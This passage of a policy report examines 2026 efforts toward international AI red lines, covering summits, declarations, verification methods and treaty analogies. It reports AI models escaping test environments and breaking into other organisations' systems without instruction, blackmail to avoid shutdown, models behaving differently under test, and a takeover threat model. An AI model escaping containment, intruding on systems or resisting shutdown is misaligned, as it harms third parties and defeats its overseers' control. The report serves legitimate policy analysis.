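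The organisers' plan for 2026 was more modest. Governments would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a clear list in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would welcome the list and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. Even if the plan had succeeded, the year could have ended with the start of negotiations rather than the enforceable agreement in the Call.

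### What governments did with the request

The Indian summit did not produce the first red lines. The campaign's organisers held a workshop in Delhi alongside it, but their account of their progress mentions no prohibition, binding promise or system of checks that governments agreed there. By then they had met diplomats from over twenty countries, so governments knew about the request.

UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that in June a scientific panel set up by the UN warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through misuse. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Countries could discuss AI there, but the Dialogue had no power to bind them or inspect anybody, and it does not seem to have produced the list that the organisers wanted. Two months later, the organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations.

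Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the request on 7 September, calling on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on international red lines. He came close to naming some when he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He also wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, according to Raja's *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (2026). A week later he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Türk can press governments to act, but he cannot make rules for them or send inspectors.

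Government leaders made their own statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has signatures from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. By the next day 21 countries had signed, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and AI Safety Connect soon counted more than 27 heads of state and government. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

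The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they did not prohibit any use or behaviour. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The states would then decide at that meeting what to do. None of this binds the signatories, and "explore" commits them to very little.

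Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called the leaders' proposal an excellent first step but not enough. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he asked for binding, independent oversight and warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability in return for their cooperation. He noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves proposed on-site inspectors the week before.

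### A narrower request

Two of the Global Call's three organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, responded to the leaders on 24 September together with AI Safety Connect, which runs events on AI safety. They welcomed the leaders' call in a statement titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". They prioritised asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", rather than asking again for a whole list of red lines.

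The organisers argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. If they are right, this limit would leave more time to agree on the others. It also goes further than the Beijing red line, which allowed a system to improve itself with human approval and assistance. But because the limit would end once the process is safe, it is closer to an intolerable-risk threshold than to a permanent prohibition.

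Under one proposal, governments would use the companies' existing limits to set a common threshold, and an independent body would verify compliance. This would combine the two routes, since developers would supply the technical starting point but would no longer judge their own compliance. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, even those they use only internally. Covering internal use matters for recursive self-improvement, because an AI system could do a great deal of research inside a company before its release. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish what they found. Companies would have to investigate serious incidents and report them publicly, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down.

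The narrower request is easier to explain to a minister than a list of ten examples, but it may be harder to agree on. Few governments would publicly defend social scoring or AI control of nuclear weapons, whereas leading companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement for commercial advantage.

### The Paris Call and the deadline

Governments and companies continued to prefer voluntary promises. The White House's accord with six companies is also voluntary, so it does not bind them in law. At a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories.

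The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories committed to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which adds little in countries without such standards.

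The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because developers promised to be able to stop a model but named no level of risk at which they would have to. CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although Google and Meta had both signed in Seoul.

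On 23 November, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request is not binding, and it covers managing risks in general rather than prohibiting particular uses or behaviours.

As of early December 2026, there is no international agreement on AI red lines, and governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. They do not appear to have even begun negotiating a treaty. If they adopt Guterres's timetable, they will have until November 2027 to agree on a framework, which might not contain any red lines.

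## Whether red lines can be defined, verified and enforced

Diplomatic delay only partly explains why no agreement exists. Critics also doubt that anyone could write red lines precisely enough, check whether developers keep to them, or do anything about a powerful state that ignores them.

### Precise lines and the dangers they stand for

A precise red line may miss the danger that people fear. A forecaster interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said of limits on self-improving AI, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The paper is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. The 25 included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics.

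Suppose a regulator banned any model that scored above 80% on a test of AI research skills. Inspectors could apply the rule easily, but a developer could keep a dangerous model just below the threshold, and a harmless model might exceed it. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but compliance is much harder to measure.

The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, though 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even supporters saw problems with red lines, and several interviewees preferred to make companies report on their progress. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a prohibition. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers oppose red lines, but more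 useful for understanding their reasons.

Limits on help with biological weapons have a similar problem. They often refer to "meaningful uplift", a substantial increase in what a person can do with a model compared with what they could do without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that the phrase identifies the right danger but lacks the quantitative measure needed to enforce limits consistently. Two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, both with reasonable arguments.

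One remedy is to estimate the risk itself. An analyst breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step with and without AI, and combines these estimates with the likely number of attempts and the harm from each. A law can then set the limit as an amount of harm. California's law on frontier AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

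The estimates are the least reliable part of a risk model. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models are built on the assumption that none are. As attackers start using AI routinely, it also becomes harder to estimate how well they would do without it.

Supporters of red lines can reply that laws often rely on imperfect proxies. A speed limit is useful even though it does not measure how dangerous a driver is, and legislators can set it well below the speed at which most people crash. The same approach would work for AI if governments accepted that it would prohibit some harmless systems. It would work best for self-replication, where the forbidden behaviour is fairly easy to describe, and worst for uplift. Governments could find out how serious the problem is by giving several independent teams the same definition and models and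 counting how often their verdicts agree.

### Has AI crossed the line on self-improvement?

The Beijing red line on self-improvement limits what an AI system "should be able to" do without human approval, so it bans a capability. If it had used the words "must not", it would have banned only the act. A model that could train a better successor on its own, but never did so without permission, would violate the actual wording but not the alternative. The difference is easy to miss, and Field and colleagues quote the line both ways in the same paper.

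Their interviewees expected AI research to become automated in stages. AI would first make human researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. A ban on the act would apply only if a system ran whole cycles without approval, while a ban on the capability would apply as soon as a system was able to.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup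 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

METR measured how fast people and AI progress together, which does not show that any model has improved itself without approval. Anthropic's researchers chose to use AI in their work, so a ban on unapproved self-improvement would not apply. It is unclear whether a model has crossed a red line based on capability, because a model could double the pace of this joint work and still be unable to do all of it alone.

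Anthropic meets its own threshold for the pace of progress if it observes or expects twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the confidential version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

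In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

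The number did not remove the need for judgement, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of uncertainty, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. It did give outsiders a specific claim to dispute. The word "expect" lets a company act before the danger arrives, but makes the threshold harder to check, since an inspector would have to judge a forecast. Better measurement may not come soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

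### What an inspector could check

One interviewee at a leading AI company predicted that getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". Verification could draw on several kinds of evidence, but each has gaps.

An inspector can test a model by asking it to do what a red line forbids in a closed environment. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. A model that fails may still have it, because it may have needed better tools or instructions, or may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also worried that developers would tailor models to the tests, and that some tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. METR and Apollo Research already test some models before release, but only by agreement with developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance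 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that evaluators describe their access as inconsistent and say it lasts days rather than weeks.

Training records, internal results and staff interviews can reveal work that no test of a finished model would show, and can also expose weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. But the developer controls the records. Before METR published its November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see. An inspector could also miss a project that the company never mentioned.

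Computing hardware is harder to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones, and keep any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. Inspectors would then know roughly how much training was going on, but not whether the resulting model deceives people or helps them make weapons. Developers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, which is why Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development.

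Incident reports cover what happens outside the laboratory, but only if someone notices and reports it. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no reporting duty of their own for serious AI incidents. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

The case for verification depends on combining these checks. A company that hid a large training run from its auditors would also have to account for the chips and rely on its staff to stay silent. Combining checks works better for limits on training than for limits on behaviour, because a finished model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. Current law makes little use of these methods. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, 56% of which do not specify who would detect a breach.

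### The 2026 incidents

AI systems have already done some things that red lines would forbid. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that nobody had told the models to do this and that OpenAI took several days to realise. Anthropic then searched its past tests and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems, in cases going back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests.

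These events would violate a simple ban on AI systems entering computers without permission. They might also violate the Beijing line on cyberattacks, even though the damage seems to have been limited, because that line prohibits the ability to cause serious losses.

How the incidents came to light partly supports both sides. Anthropic's records were good enough for it to find breaches months later, so an inspector with access to those records might have found the breaches too. But Anthropic looked only after a competitor's disclosure, and until then a register of reported incidents would not have included them.

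On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks. They wrote in an open letter that such models should at first be isolated from outside networks and subject to independent oversight (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The body would also keep a registry of significant incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists warned that worse incidents could follow (Karadeglija, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026).

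Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI. He may well be right about the cause, since badly secured test environments played a part. Even if so, that is not a reason to reject the letter's main request, because containment standards address engineering failures. His view is a stronger objection to treating the incidents as evidence that AI will escape human control altogether.

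Access for inspectors also depends on governments. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the UK institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only two days before the letter appeared. If governments do grant access, they could test the inspections by having a developer plant violations in its models and records. If inspectors missed most of them, a treaty that relied on such inspections would be hard to defend.

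### Lessons from weapons treaties

A powerful state may go unpunished even for a breach that everyone can see. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international rules cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.

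Advocates of red lines answer by pointing to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which rival states signed despite their distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation that inspects factories and stockpiles. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons again after it joined in 2013, but inspectors established that its forces were responsible.

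The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body. The Soviet Union helped to found the convention, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it doubted that inspectors could detect violations in a field where the same equipment is used for both medicine and weapons.

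For verification, AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons. A data centre for training leading models is large and uses a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find it more easily than a small biology laboratory. But a copied model is easy to hide and has many legitimate uses. A treaty on large training runs could therefore borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, while a treaty on how people use existing models would have the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

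Finke attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and cites John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to such a war. Many governments do not yet seem to fear AI in this way. Treaties also commonly let members leave, so a red line in such a treaty would bind only the states that stayed. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

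In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that the United States and China can agree on a red line on how AI is used. But they arranged no inspections, and neither country has much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. A similar statement would not be enough to limit AI development, because cheating could give either country a large advantage.

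### National laws as a starting point

Governments could start with red lines in domestic law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, Brazil, India and the UK. Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 were on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the bans on uses were binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None set a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

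The researchers found the fewest prohibitions in the areas of greatest potential harm. They found only one on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks, although there may be rules in defence law that they did not examine. One of the researchers belongs to The Future Society, which helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but the counts support the sceptics at least as much as the campaign.

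The researchers argue that countries can fill many of these gaps before any international agreement. A country without a leading developer can't control how a model is built, but it can block the model's sale. The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent already requires developers to build in safeguards. If a large market excluded a popular model over a red line, and the developer changed the model rather than leave, it would be much harder to claim that red lines are unenforceable. Nobody has tried this yet with the most dangerous capabilities.

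### Banning superintelligence instead

Some critics think behavioural red lines would come too late. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want states to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. According to CyberScoop, an October 2025 statement signed by Bengio and Hinton called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

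Scher and colleagues note that developers cannot directly set the goals of the AI systems they train, and expect this still to be true when superintelligence arrives. A system that powerful could permanently take control from people, leaving nobody able to punish its first serious breach or learn from it. If AI automates AI research, the final steps to superintelligence could take only months.

One draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. Because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective, the treaty would also prohibit some AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition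 that would impose sanctions on states that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

The proposed treaty is partly easier to define than a narrow red line, since inspectors can count computing operations more reliably than they can measure uplift. But its ban on research is vague, because somebody has to decide which ideas lead towards superintelligence. The treaty would also be harder to enforce, since the leading companies would have to give up their main goal. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice useful technology, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

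Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried that an early limit would block useful work. One said that AI might reach a feared threshold, such as automating research, and it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". This is a good argument against a low, permanent limit on computing, but a weaker one against a ban on self-replication without permission, which would hinder researchers little if the danger turned out to be small.

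Behavioural red lines may come too late if there is little warning. If tests reveal a dangerous capability well before a system can act on it without human help, a ban on that capability leaves time to respond. If the capability appears suddenly, or the system can hide it, only an earlier limit on development would help.

An early limit would do less damage if governments could relax it. Finke suggests a ban for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. But he finds that the easier a condition is to verify, the less accurately it tends to show whether the danger has passed. Negotiators would therefore face the same forecasting problem again in deciding when to lift the ban.
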